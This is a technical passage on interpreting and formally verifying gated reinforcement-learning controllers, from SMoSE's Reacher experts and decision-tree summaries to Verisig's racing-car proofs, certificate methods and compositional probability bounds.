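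Vincze and colleagues publish a reading of every expert in SMoSE's policy for Reacher, a robot arm with two joints that has to bring its fingertip to a randomly placed target. The target's position is (x_T, y_T), and Δx and Δy are the fingertip's coordinates minus the target's, so Δy is negative when the fingertip is below the target. Each expert has a score, which the router uses, and formulas for the torques τ₁ and τ₂ on the joints, which can range from −1 to 1. These are the published formulas for two of the eight experts, without the small weights:

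| Expert | Score | τ₁ | τ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.9y_T − 5.8Δy | 2.9y_T + 4.8Δx | −3.6x_T + 2.4Δx + 5.0Δy |
| 4 | 4.1y_T + 2.1Δx − 6.0Δy | −3.9x_T | 2.9Δy |

Suppose the target is at (0.1, 0.1) and the fingertip at (0.05, 0). Expert 3 scores 0.97, Expert 4 scores 0.91 and the others score less. Expert 3 has the highest score, so it acts. It applies almost no torque to the first joint (0.05) and nearly the maximum to the second (−0.98). If the fingertip is at (0.15, 0) instead, Expert 4's score rises to 1.12 while Expert 3's stays the same. Expert 4 then acts, applying torques of −0.39 to the first joint and −0.29 to the second.

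According to Vincze and colleagues, most of Expert 3's terms move the fingertip away from the target. They suggest this likely builds momentum, which other experts use in later steps. They write that Expert 4 also tends to move away from the target, but they don't suggest a purpose for it.

An auditor who checked each expert on its own might require it to bring the fingertip closer to the target. Both experts would probably fail, but that verdict could be wrong. A swing in the wrong direction might help the arm build momentum, much as the car in MountainCar has to roll backwards before it can climb. But the coefficients would look the same if Expert 3 simply wasted effort and the other experts made up for it. Telling the two explanations apart would require running the arm to see what happens after Expert 3 acts, or retraining the policy without Expert 3 and comparing the results.

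The coefficients don't even establish that an expert moves the fingertip away. A torque turns a joint, and the direction in which this moves the fingertip depends on the arm's posture. With the fingertip at (0.15, 0), the second segment of the arm points right, so a clockwise torque on its joint lowers the fingertip, away from the target above it. Now move the target and the fingertip 0.25 to the left. Expert 4 still has the highest score, because x_T appears in none of the published scores, and it still applies −0.29 to the second joint. But the segment now points left, so the same torque raises the fingertip towards the target. (This takes negative torque as clockwise. With the opposite convention, the two cases swap.)

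A linear gate allows checks that would be hopeless with 2.1 million weights. Vincze and colleagues write that the gate chooses Expert 7 when the target is on the negative side of the y-axis and the fingertip is far above it. Expert 7's score is −2.5y_T + 6.4Δy, which is a weighted average of the scores of Expert 1 (2.7y_T − 5.6Δy), Expert 2 (−3.5y_T + 8.3Δy) and Expert 8 (−2.6y_T + 10.3Δy), with weights of about 15%, 77% and 8%. An average can't be higher than all the numbers in it, so if the published formulas were complete, Expert 7 would never have the highest score and the gate would never choose it.

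Either the router never uses this expert, or the omitted weights matter. They could easily matter, because the router also receives the sines and cosines of the joint angles, which can be as large as 1. A weight of 0.1 on one of these inputs could therefore have reversed Expert 3's narrow lead over Expert 4.

The reading of Expert 1 is also inconsistent. The printed formulas give x_T and y_T positive weights, but the explanation beside them describes torques that oppose both coordinates. Someone would need the original weights to tell which is correct.

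### Decision trees as a summary of the gate

Vincze and colleagues also fit decision trees to the router to make it easier to read. They take states from the training record, label each with the expert that the router selects, and fit a separate tree for each expert to predict whether that expert acts in a given state. The trees for Reacher have a depth of 3, so a reader needs at most three comparisons to get a prediction. Some of these comparisons involve joint angles and angular velocities, which the published scores do not include.

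The description of the method doesn't include how often the trees agree with the router, and there are reasons to expect frequent disagreement. A tree this shallow can only approximate a sloping boundary with a few steps. Because each tree is separate, two of them can also match the same state, or none may match it.

The training procedure also gives rare cases extra weight, so that the states where a tree's expert acts count as much in total as the far more numerous states where it doesn't. Suppose each expert acts in 100 of 800 states, and its tree is right 90% of the time in both groups. The tree correctly outputs yes in 90 states, but it also outputs yes in 70 states where another expert acts. Only 56% of its yes outputs are correct, even though the tree is 90% accurate overall.

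This matters for an audit because the router, not the trees, controls the arm. An auditor may want to know, for example, whether Expert 4 ever acts when the fingertip is already on the target. The router may select Expert 4 there even if the tree doesn't. The auditor can check more directly with the published scores. With Δx and Δy at zero, Expert 4 scores 4.1y_T, the highest score whenever y_T is positive, so the router does select it in those cases unless the omitted weights change the result.

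Vincze and colleagues warn that explanations fitted to an opaque controller only approximate it, and that nobody should trust such an approximation when the stakes are high. Their router can be read without the trees, so an auditor can use a tree to find a question and check the answer against the router. With a neural gate, the auditor would have to rely on the tree. The designer could also use the trees as the gate, with a rule for ties. The trees would then describe the gate exactly, but the resulting policy would be new and need testing again.

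### Can people predict what these policies will do?

In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested people on decision trees with linear controllers at the leaves. Such a tree is a gated policy whose gate and sub-policies people can both read. Participants worked out the acceleration and lane-change commands a model would give in two simulated driving tasks. They did this three times for each of three models: the tree, the same tree written out as a paragraph, and a neural network.

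Participants found the tree and the paragraph easier to simulate and quicker to check than the network, and rated them more interpretable (p < 0.001 for the ratings). The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly on any of these measures. When participants were also told about the driving situation, they got faster with the network but slightly slower with the tree and the paragraph. They may have been guessing the network's output from what a sensible driver would do, which is risky for an overseer, who has to notice when a controller does something a sensible driver would not.

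Other studies are smaller or set easier tasks. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 15 people, who traced a tree, a list of rules and a simplified network by hand to predict which way each would push a cart. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) describes a questionnaire in which people read a logic program extracted from a robot's neural policy and chose between two angles, the policy's actual output and one with the opposite sign. Accuracy was always above the 50% expected from guessing, but people only had to get the direction right, and the paper calls the experiment minimal.

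*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) uses a similar prediction task for Atari games. Participants see a game state and a simple model distilled from the original policy, and infer the agent's next action. They also watch pairs of clips, one of the original policy playing and one of the simple model, and rate their trust in each on a five-point scale. The simple models take 16 inputs, which a neural network computes from the screen. A tree may therefore test whether feature 7 exceeds 0.3, and a person can easily look up the answer without knowing what it means. A language model puts the policies into words, but somebody then has to check its descriptions. The trust ratings are also weak evidence about oversight, because a viewer can trust an agent that plays well without being able to predict it.

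Studies with people are expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, propose measuring interpretability without them. They use the time a policy takes to compute one action to estimate the effort of tracing a decision, and the policy's size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading all of it. These two measures can differ greatly for a deep tree.

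To make the comparison fair, Kohler and colleagues first rewrote every policy as a plain program that runs its operations one after another, without shortcuts such as matrix multiplication. Without this step, policies of the same type scored almost the same even when they had very different numbers of parameters. They distilled about 40,000 policies and reported that their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of user studies. They also found that no type of policy offers the best trade-off between interpretability and performance in every task.

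How hard it is to trace a single action depends heavily on the gate. SMoSE's policy for Reacher has 480 adjustable numbers, of which 144 are active in any one step. To trace one action of the HyperCombinator on the cart, a person would have to work through the gate's 2.1 million weights to find out which five weights to use. Neither the time a trace takes nor the size of the policy shows whether the inputs mean anything to the reader.

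None of these user studies compares a neural gate with a readable one over the same sub-policies, so they can't show how much harder an opaque gate makes oversight. Researchers could measure this by asking participants which sub-policy will act in each state and what it will do, then scoring the two answers separately.

### Does splitting only move the complexity into the gate?

Any controller that chooses from a finite list of actions can be turned into a gated policy with readable sub-policies. The designer writes one sub-policy for each action, such as "always left" and "always right", and uses the original controller as the gate. The resulting policy behaves exactly as the controller did and is no easier to understand. Readable sub-policies alone therefore don't show that a controller has become easier to oversee.

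The HyperCombinator is open to this objection. Wabartha and Pineau say they reduce the number of sub-policies while keeping the complexity of the partition, which is how the gate divides the state space. On the cheetah task, they tried gates ranging from two layers of 64 units to three layers of 1,024, and chose the settings by the reward the policy earned, without considering how easy the gate was to read.

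Even if an overseer can't read the gate, a short list of sub-policies limits what the controller can do at any one step. Wabartha and Pineau point out that an agent with 64 sub-policies can respond in at most 64 different ways, and people can inspect each of them. An overseer can therefore use the list to prove things about the controller that hold for every possible gate. If all eight sub-policies for the cart keep the force below some limit in every permitted state, so does the whole policy. Similarly, if none of a car's sub-policies ever brakes, the car can't brake.

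This reply is much weaker for behaviour over many steps. With two sub-policies, an episode of 200 steps has 2²⁰⁰ possible sequences of choices. If one sub-policy always pushes the cart left and the other always pushes it right, these sequences include every way of balancing or dropping the pole, and the gate alone determines which one happens.

The objection therefore holds when the gate is a large network and the overseer wants to know why the controller acted or where its actions will lead. It doesn't rule out useful limits on single actions, and it is much weaker when the gate is small. In MoËT's policy for balancing a pole, all the complexity moved into the gate, but the gate was just one inequality with four weights.

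## How is a single sub-policy specified and checked?

A sub-policy can only be right or wrong relative to its contract. For a sub-policy that steers a small racing car through a right turn in a corridor, the precondition is an entry region (a range of positions, headings and speeds), and the postcondition is an exit region (part of the next corridor, with the car pointing along it). The contract also needs an unsafe region (everything too close to a wall) and a time limit T. If sₜ is the car's state at step t, the contract is:

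if s₀ is in the entry region, then some sₜ with t ≤ T is in the exit region, and none of s₀, …, sₜ is in the unsafe region.

The exit region and the time limit are easy to forget. Without them, a sub-policy that parks the car in the middle of the corridor would pass the check.

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, checked neural networks that steer a real car of this kind. They required a car that starts within a 20-centimetre-wide range in the middle of the corridor to stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds, roughly the time it takes to reach the middle of the next corridor. Because they set no exit region, a car that found room to turn round and drive back would also have met this requirement. The car couldn't have met it by parking, because the throttle was fixed.

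People have to write these contracts and choose the numbers in them. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) automate part of this work in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*. A designer describes the whole task in a language called SpectRL, and a program breaks it into smaller tasks, each with a start region, a target region and a region to avoid. The designer still decides what counts as unsafe and where the car should end up.

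A check can show that a sub-policy meets its contract, but not that the contract is good. The contract for the right turn doesn't cover a car that arrives too fast or at the wrong angle, so the sub-policy may do anything in those cases. The contract also omits whatever its author didn't think of, such as a second car in the corridor. Finally, it assumes that the car is approaching a right turn, which the gate must identify correctly.

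### Turning the policy into a formula

A decision tree or a set of linear rules is a list of cases, so a program can translate it directly into logic. Suppose a cart's position p lies between 0 and 1. If p is above 0.5, the policy moves the cart 0.3 to the left, and otherwise it moves the cart 0.3 to the right. To prove that the cart never leaves the range, an engineer gives a solver the opposite claim, where q is the cart's next position:

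0 ≤ p ≤ 1, and (p > 0.5 and q = p − 0.3, or p ≤ 0.5 and q = p + 0.3), and (q < 0 or q > 1).

In the first case, q lies between 0.2 and 0.7, and in the second, between 0.3 and 0.8. No values of p and q satisfy the whole formula, so it is unsatisfiable. This is the proof, and it covers infinitely many positions without trying each one. A single step is enough here because the range from 0 to 1 is an invariant.

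Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, did this for a simplified game of Pong. A ball bounces around a field 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player moves an 8-unit paddle along the bottom. The ball's vertical speed is at least 1, so it needs at most 40 steps to cross the field and come back. Bastani and colleagues therefore set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies from there, and the player never loses. The formula contains a copy of the policy and of the ball's motion for each step.

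Bastani and colleagues used VIPER to distill a neural network into a 31-node decision tree. The tree played perfectly in tests, but the solver Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can oscillate and miss it. They examined this case and found a group of states in which the tree chose a clearly bad action. They added a node at the top of the tree to override that action, and Z3 then proved that the player never loses. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also worked, although that changes the game rather than the policy. Each check took just under five seconds.

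The original network didn't have this fault, so distillation probably introduced it. But Bastani and colleagues point out that they had no way of knowing whether the network had other faults.

The proof holds for a frictionless ball with perfect bounces. For the real Atari version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues had no model of the game's dynamics, so they couldn't prove that their 769-node tree never loses. They instead measured its robustness, meaning how far the inputs can move from a given state before the tree's action changes. This took under three seconds for each of five states. They also ran Reluplex, a tool for neural networks, on a separately trained network at the same states. It took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of them and timed out after an hour on the fifth. However, robustness isn't a closed-loop property, so a policy that always moves the paddle left would be perfectly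 robust even though it would soon miss the ball.

Their cart-pole proof is weaker than the one for toy Pong. They wanted to show that the pole never tips past a certain angle if the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity all start between −0.05 and 0.05. The true equations of motion are nonlinear and the property has no time limit, so they used a linear approximation and checked only the first ten steps. Z3 proved this simplified version for a three-node tree in 1.5 seconds. The approximation is good while the pole is nearly upright, but the proof doesn't rule out a fall after the tenth step, and a test episode lasts 200 steps.

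Vasic and colleagues used the same property, ten steps and linear approximation for MoËT. They also had to encode the gate, whose softmax contains exponentials that solvers handle badly. A hard gate uses only the tree with the highest weight. Because all the weights have the same denominator and the exponential function always increases, that tree also has the highest linear score, so the encoding can compare the scores and leave out the exponentials. All the policies they tried passed, and the time taken depended more on the number of trees than on their depth.

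### Following every state the system can reach

Formulas like these work best when the policy and the world are both made of linear pieces. For networks with smooth curves and for realistic equations of motion, engineers often use reachability analysis. A program starts with the whole entry region and computes a set that contains every state the system could be in a moment later, then repeats the step from that set. The sub-policy meets its contract if these sets never touch the unsafe region and one of them lies entirely inside the exit region within the time limit.

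These sets are over-approximations, so if they stay clear of the walls, the car does too, at least in the model. If a set touches a wall, the car might crash, or the set might just be too large.

The excess grows because each step starts from the previous step's overestimate. For example, suppose the program stores the possible states as an upright square, and each step rotates every state by 45 degrees around the square's centre. After one step, the true set is a tilted square, so the program stores the smallest upright square around it, whose sides are √2 times as long. The next step rotates this larger square, and the sides grow by √2 again. After eight steps, every state is back where it started, but the program's square is 16 times too wide. Better shapes slow this growth but don't stop it. Boundaries in the policy make it worse, because the program has to follow both actions when a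 set crosses the line between "left" and "right".

Verisig, the tool that Ivanov and colleagues built for closed-loop checks, passes the network and the machine to the same reachability program. It works with networks whose neurons apply the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For a fixed x, the quantity g(t) = σ(tx) starts at 0.5 when t = 0 and reaches σ(x) when t = 1, and in between it obeys the equation

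dg/dt = x · g · (1 − g).

A neuron's output is thus the end point of a short motion, so a program written to track moving machines can also track a signal through the network layer by layer.

Ivanov and colleagues tested Verisig on MountainCar, using a network with two layers of 16 neurons. People normally consider this task solved when the average reward over 100 runs is at least 90. They wanted to prove that the reward is at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. The network acts very differently across this range, which makes the sets larger, so they divided the range into 13 slices and checked each separately. Verisig verified 12 slices, in 8 to 24 minutes each. It failed on the slice from −0.6 to −0.59, and a test run from −0.6 earned a reward of only 88, so the failure was not an artefact of the approximation.

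The racing car is much harder to verify. Each of its laser scanner's 1,081 rays may hit different walls depending on where the car is, so Verisig has to follow many combinations of rays and walls. It verified seven of the twelve networks that used only 21 rays. With 41 rays, it handled one of two networks, except for 2 of the 100 slices of the starting range, which it failed to finish within 24 hours. The average slice took over three hours, so a single 20-centimetre starting range needed about two weeks of computing on one processor core. Verisig verified none of the networks with 61 rays. All of these networks had two layers of 64 or 128 neurons.

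Ivanov and colleagues then drove the real car. They had modeled it with the equations for a bicycle and ignored sideways slip, partly because most verification tools don't support the function needed to calculate it. More importantly, they had assumed that the scanner always works, but when a ray bounces off a shiny surface, the scanner reads that direction as clear.

With most shiny surfaces covered, the car avoided the walls in 109 of 120 runs. The five networks that Verisig failed to verify were safe almost as often (45 of 50 runs) as the seven it verified (64 of 70), although Ivanov and colleagues write that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour in this setting. A network that Verisig fails to verify isn't necessarily unsafe. In the unmodified corridor, one of the verified networks crashed in all ten of its runs. The proof was still correct for the model, in which the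 scanner never misses a wall.

### Certificates

Engineers can also prove the whole contract by checking single steps, without following the system through a whole run. To do this, they find a certificate, a function V that gives every state a number. Suppose V is never negative, is at most 1 in the entry region, is above 1 in the unsafe region, and falls by at least 0.01 in every step until the system reaches its target. A system that starts in the entry region can't get into the unsafe region, because V would have to rise. It also has to reach the target within 100 steps, because V would otherwise drop below zero.

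The conditions have to hold in infinitely many states, but checking a grid of points can cover them all if there is a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the quantities change. Suppose V falls by at least 0.3 from every grid point, the size of the fall changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, and no state is more than 0.1 from a grid point. Then V falls by at least 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.1 from every state. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 50 points per variable, two variables need 2,500 points, four need 6.25 million, and the 24 variables of BipedalWalker would need about 6 × 10⁴⁰.

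Bastani and colleagues used a certificate to prove that a cart-pole policy is stable, meaning that the system settles back to rest with the pole upright. Their earlier trees and networks had perfect scores but weren't stable, since the score only required the pole not to fall. So they trained a three-node tree, with linear formulas at its leaves, to imitate a controller from classical control theory. To verify it, they approximated the equations of motion with polynomials and used an optimization method that proves an expression is never negative by rewriting it as a sum of squares. This method took 3.9 seconds to verify a region containing every state whose four variables are within 0.03 of zero. An exhaustive search ran for more than ten minutes and verified a region with 10⁻¹⁵ of that volume.

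This proof has a gap that matters for gated policies. The certificate applies to the linear formula at one leaf, and Bastani and colleagues take the part of the certified region that belongs to that leaf. But the state could leave the leaf even as V falls, and another formula would then apply. To close the gap, one has to shrink the region to the states with V below some level, chosen low enough that they all lie inside the leaf.

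When the world is noisy, V can be required to fall only on average. Žikelić and colleagues require V to be at most 1 at the start and at least λ in the unsafe region, and its expected value must fall in every step until the system reaches the target or V rises above λ. The probability of ever entering the unsafe region is then at most 1/λ. For example, if λ is 10, a 20% chance of entering the unsafe region would bring the average of V to at least 2, which is impossible because the average starts at no more than 1 and can only fall. They also prove a tighter bound, using a limit on how much V can rise in one step. In their example with λ = 100, this raises the guaranteed probability of staying safe from 99% to about 99.9%.

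The test case was a point that moves through nine rooms, with random noise added to each step. Its state has only two variables. Each short trip between rooms had its own neural network and certificate, trained with a limit of four hours per trip. For the nine trips that passed, the verified lower bound on the probability of arriving without touching a wall ranged from 57.7% to 75.1%. The real success rates may be much higher, but a 75% guarantee would be too low to approve a vehicle. The method also needs a known model of the motion and the noise.

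### Trees that match a network exactly

A proof about a distilled tree doesn't apply to the network that the tree imitates. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* by building a tree that chooses the same action as the network for every possible input. Engineers can then run the network and verify the tree.

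The method works for ReLU networks that choose from a list of actions. It starts with all possible inputs, finds a ReLU that is on for some of them and off for others, and splits the inputs into those two groups. It repeats this in each branch until every ReLU is either always on or always off, which makes the network's output scores linear. It then splits again wherever the ranking of two actions' scores changes. A branch becomes a leaf when only one action can have the highest score. The algorithm never creates branches that no input can reach, so the tree is much smaller than it would be with a branch for every on-off pattern. Every conversion in the experiments took less than a minute.

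Chang and colleagues first tried to put a whole run into one formula, as in toy Pong. For MountainCar, they used a network with a single hidden neuron, whose equivalent tree has three leaves. Within 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours), the solver could handle runs of up to 38 steps with the network and 64 with the tree. For the cart-pole task, it could handle at most ten steps with either. They then switched to reachability analysis, enclosing the possible states in a rectangle every step or two. This was up to 21 times faster with the trees than with the networks for MountainCar, over 200 steps, and up to twice as fast for the cart-pole task, over 25 steps. The speed-up was larger for networks with more layers.

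These trees improve verification without reducing performance, but they aren't necessarily readable. They contain every quirk of the network, and their size can grow quickly with the number of inputs.

### Do sub-policies still have to be simple?

Tools for checking whole networks have improved since the racing-car experiments. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) presents CoVeNN, which splits one large verification problem into a series of smaller ones. It works out assumptions that link the smaller problems and passes each problem to an existing verifier, which then needs less memory. In a test with 7 networks and 140 properties, CoVeNN verified nearly seven times as many problems as state-of-the-art verifiers. Designers who use such a tool don't have to replace the network with something simpler. But CoVeNN verifies only the network's behaviour,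 and a contract for a right turn also involves the car, the scanner and the corridor.

In the racing-car study, the network accounted for about 10% of the verification time. Most of the rest was spent on the model of the car and its scanner, so a simpler controller would have saved little time directly. Network size was also a poor guide to difficulty. Verisig checked some networks with 128 neurons per layer faster than others with 64, and Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a large network that responds smoothly can be easier to verify than a small one whose output changes abruptly.

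Shorter tasks can make verification easier even when the policies stay complex. In the nine-room experiment, the same training and verification procedure gave no guarantee for a network that had to make the whole journey but succeeded for networks that only had to make part of it. A small tree or linear rule is still the better choice when an engineer wants a solver to return a proof or a counterexample within seconds. For the car, Ivanov and colleagues recommend using the structure of the track to avoid verifying long runs, by proving a property of each segment and then connecting the proofs.

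## When do proofs about the parts add up to a proof about the whole?

A car can finish a right turn exactly as its contract requires and still enter the next segment in a position that no contract covers. To rule this out, Ivanov and colleagues set two conditions in their 2021 paper on the simulated racing car:

1. From every state in a segment's entry region, the controller takes the car to the segment's exit region within a limited time. On the way, the car touches no wall and doesn't leave the segment anywhere else.
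2. Every state in the exit region also lies in the entry region of any segment that may come next.

If the car starts in an entry region, these conditions prove that it is safe on a track of any length. Suppose the car enters segment k in that segment's entry region. By condition 1, it safely reaches the exit region, and by condition 2, it is then in the entry region of segment k + 1. The same reasoning applies to every later segment. This is a proof by induction, like the one behind an invariant, except that each step is a whole segment.

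If five types of segment can follow each other in any order, the full proof consists of five proofs about driving and 25 comparisons between one segment's exit region and the next segment's entry region. Together these cover all 9,765,625 (5¹⁰) possible tracks of ten segments and every longer track. Each driving proof starts from its own entry region, so over-approximation can't build up from one segment to the next.

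Condition 2 requires the whole exit region to fit inside the next entry region, not just overlap it. If cars leave a turn between 75 and 83 centimetres from the left wall and the next entry region runs from 70 to 80, no contract covers a car at 82. The designer could widen the entry region, but the controller would then have to handle more starting positions, which makes condition 1 harder to prove.

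### Training the racing car

The car drives through corridors 1.5 metres wide, with straight sections, 90-degree turns and sharp 120-degree turns. Its throttle is fixed, with a top speed of 2.4 metres per second, and the controller sets the steering ten times a second. The controllers and the proof use only 21 of the laser scanner's 1,081 rays, because verification gets exponentially harder as the number of rays grows.

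The method allows a separate network for each type of segment, but Ivanov and colleagues trained only two, one for each kind of right turn. For left turns, they mirror the scan and reverse the steering command. The 90-degree network also drives the straights, since it keeps the car near the middle. Its training reward was higher for driving in the middle after a turn, partly so that the exit region would fit the next entry region. Training took about 15 minutes.

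For comparison, Ivanov and colleagues trained single networks to drive one complete track. None finished a lap safely, even with 256 neurons per layer or with the car's exact position as input. The composed controller learned quickly and completed the track. This is evidence that splitting the task helps training. However, the comparison favours the composed controller, because people had divided the track into segments beforehand and the gate was pre-trained. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that a larger single network or a different reward might have worked.

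### Finding the entry and exit regions

Choosing the regions by hand is difficult because they depend on each other. Ivanov and colleagues use an algorithm that represents each region as a box, with lower and upper limits for position, heading and speed. The algorithm runs simulations from random states and collects two kinds of example. If the car crashes from some state, the entry box must exclude that state. If the car gets from one state to another and a box contains the first state, the corresponding exit or entry box must contain the second.

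Suppose a car enters a turn 78 centimetres from the wall and leaves it at 81. If the entry box contains 78, the exit box has to contain 81, and so does the entry box of every segment that may follow. The algorithm then has to check what happens to cars that enter at 81. It enlarges the boxes only as far as the examples require, and it fails if a box would have to include a state that leads to a crash. Simulations can miss a bad state, so the resulting boxes are only candidates, and a verification tool still has to prove condition 1 for them.

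The entry box is the same for every segment because any segment can follow any other. It is only 8 centimetres wide and 24 centimetres long. The car's heading must be within about a quarter of a degree of straight ahead, and its speed must be exactly 2.4 metres per second, so the proof doesn't cover a car that starts from rest. For the proof, Ivanov and colleagues enlarged the boxes slightly to allow for over-approximation.

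### Putting the gate inside the proof

The car's gate, the mode predictor, consists of six small networks. One identifies the type of segment the car is entering. The other five are exit detectors, one for each segment type. The gate keeps its current choice until the matching exit detector signals that the car has left the segment, and then it uses the first network again.

This gate can mistake a long approach to a sharp turn for a straight, because the scanner has a range of only 5 metres. In simulations, the gate sometimes chose the wrong type of segment when the car was far from a turn, then corrected itself as the car got closer. Ivanov and colleagues trained it so that if the first network makes an error, the exit detector for the wrongly chosen segment should reject the choice at the next step.

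They don't assume that this correction works. Condition 1 applies to the complete controller, including the gate and every network it might select. When the verification tool tracks the car through a sharp right turn, it includes cases where the gate selects the wrong network for a while. The car has to reach the exit region in every case.

This proof therefore combines proofs about segments of track, not about sub-policies. Combining them covers tracks of any length, but it doesn't let engineers replace a sub-policy and recheck only that part. If they retrain the 90-degree network, for example, rechecking the 90-degree turns isn't enough, because the gate may also select that network on the approach to a sharp turn. Any change to the gate affects all five proofs.

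### What the proof cost

Ivanov and colleagues again used Verisig. They divided the entry region for each turn into 1,000 slices and checked each one separately.

| Turn | Average time per slice | Share spent on the networks |
|---|---|---|
| 90 degrees right | 5.80 hours | 5% |
| 90 degrees left | 7.08 hours | 5% |
| 120 degrees right | 12.22 hours | 5% |
| 120 degrees left | 11.41 hours | 5% |

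The proofs for the four turns take about 36,500 hours in total, or roughly four years if the slices run one after another. On the 80-core machine that Ivanov and colleagues used, they would take at least 19 days with one slice per core. Some slices took more than 60 hours because Verisig had to follow more than 70 separate cases. Left turns needed their own proofs even though the steering networks are mirror images, because the gate isn't symmetrical.

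Much of this computation is needed because the gate can react late. The controller reads the scan only every tenth of a second, and the car travels up to 24 centimetres between readings, so it can be that far into a new segment before the gate reacts. When Ivanov and colleagues ignored this delay, each turn needed only 20 slices, at two to three hours each. Including the delay made the total about 175 times larger.

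A version of the car that is given its exact position and the true type of segment was far easier to verify. Its checks took just over four hours in total, with an entry region 30 centimetres wide. It needed no separate proofs for left turns, which explains only a small part of the difference.

Straights needed a different argument because they can be any length. The car may drift out of a narrow band around its usual path before it steers back. Ivanov and colleagues proved that it always returns to this band after a certain number of steps, and that in the meantime it moves forward and stays within a wider safe band. Repeating this argument proves that the car reaches the end of any straight above a minimum length.

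They report that the finished controller is safe on every track made from the five types of segment. They needed three or four attempts with different rewards to get a controller they could verify. The result applies only to a model in which the scanner never misses a wall, an assumption that had failed in the earlier experiments with a real car.

### Multiplying probabilities

The racing-car proof leaves no room for chance. If a robot's wheels sometimes slip, a sub-policy may be able to guarantee only that it succeeds with some probability p. Suppose this guarantee holds from every state in its entry region. For two sub-policies in a row,

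P(both succeed) = Σₛ P(the first hands over in state s) · P(the second succeeds from s).

The second factor is at least p for every s, so the sum is at least p times the probability that the first sub-policy succeeds. That probability is also at least p, so the sum is at least p². For n sub-policies, the bound is pⁿ. This doesn't require their failures to be independent, because the guarantee covers whatever state the previous sub-policy ends in.

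| Sub-policies in a row | Overall guarantee if each has 0.97 | Needed from each for 0.99 overall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.859 | 0.9980 |
| 10 | 0.737 | 0.9990 |
| 50 | 0.218 | 0.9998 |

If each sub-policy is guaranteed to succeed at least 97% of the time, a sequence of ten is guaranteed to succeed only about 74% of the time. To guarantee 99% for the sequence, each sub-policy can fail at most about once in a thousand attempts.

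*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) builds a training method around this calculation. The gate chooses a new sub-policy each time the previous one reaches its exit region. For any two sub-policies, the exit region of one must lie wholly inside or wholly outside the entry region of the other, so the exit region determines which sub-policies the gate may select next.

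Neary and colleagues describe the task with a small high-level model whose states are the hand-over points and whose actions are the sub-policies. In the model, sub-policy c leads to the next point with probability p_c and to failure with probability 1 − p_c. They prove that if each sub-policy c succeeds with probability at least p_c from every entry state, the real system's probability of success is at least as high as the model's.

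The model also works in reverse. Given a target for the whole task, an optimizer searches for the lowest probabilities p_c that would meet it, and these become the training requirements. If a sub-policy still falls short after using up its training budget, the optimizer treats its estimated success rate as an upper limit and searches for another solution.

Neary and colleagues tested this in a labyrinth where the robot had to reach the goal with a probability of at least 0.95. One action in ten had the wrong effect, and touching lava ended the run. The optimizer first chose the shortest route, straight down through the lava rooms. The sub-policy for the upper lava room needed a success rate of 0.97 but reached only 0.88 after 500,000 training steps. The optimizer then switched to a longer route around the lava and required a success rate of 0.99 for each of five other sub-policies, which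 gives 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951 for the whole route. After further training, the system met the target.

This took fewer than two million training steps, while a single network needed about thirty million. Neary and colleagues call the comparison unfair, because their method is given the entry and exit regions in advance. They also built new labyrinths from familiar rooms. In one, the method correctly predicted that the existing sub-policies would meet the target before the robot had taken any steps there.

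The labyrinth result isn't a proof, however, because Neary and colleagues estimate the success rates by running each sub-policy 300 times. Even 300 successes would support a rate of only about 0.99 at 95% confidence, because a sub-policy with that true rate has a 5% chance of succeeding in all 300 runs. To support 0.999, they would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. Each run also starts from a random state in the entry region, so the pooled success rate is an average, but the theorem requires a bound for the worst entry state. Neary and colleagues describe the estimates as rough, though the model's predictions closely matched the success rates they measured for the whole system.

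Žikelić and colleagues do prove their probabilities. Their certificates cover every state in an entry region, so the bounds can be multiplied. They arrange the task as a graph in which each point is a region and each connection is a subtask. The algorithm works through the graph from the start. For each region v, it computes

P(v) = max over u of P(u) · p(u, v),

where u is a region that leads to v, and p(u, v) is the proven probability of getting from u to v. It skips any u whose P(u) is already below the target for the whole task, since further multiplication can't raise it.

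In the nine-room test, verification failed for some connections, including one on the simplest route through the bottom right room. The algorithm found another route, made up of three subtasks. The bounds for the subtasks multiply, so loose bounds quickly weaken the guarantee for the whole journey. None of the proven bounds was higher than 75.1%, so that guarantee can't exceed 0.751³, or about 42%.

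### Why an average is not enough

Suppose a sub-policy always succeeds from 97% of its entry region and always fails from the remaining 3%. Tests that sample the region evenly will give it a success rate of about 97%. But if the previous sub-policy always hands over in the bad 3%, the two will never complete the task together, even though each passed its own tests.

Each route leads to different hand-over states, so an average measured under one gate may be wrong under another that chooses different routes. A bound that holds from every entry state stays valid under any gate that selects each sub-policy only inside its entry region.

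*Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) works with averages and tries to correct for this shift. An agent has to cross a building full of moving adversaries. Each room has one policy for each exit, and a planner chooses the exit. Delgrange and colleagues show that a planner that knows only the current room may choose badly, because the right exit can depend on the door the agent came in through. They prove that remembering that door is enough.

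Delgrange and colleagues train each policy along with a simplified model of its room, then use these models to compute the best plan. During training, the designer chooses where the agent starts in each room, but in the full building, the planner and the other policies determine this. They warn that, in the worst case, the models' errors during training may be unrelated to their errors in the building.

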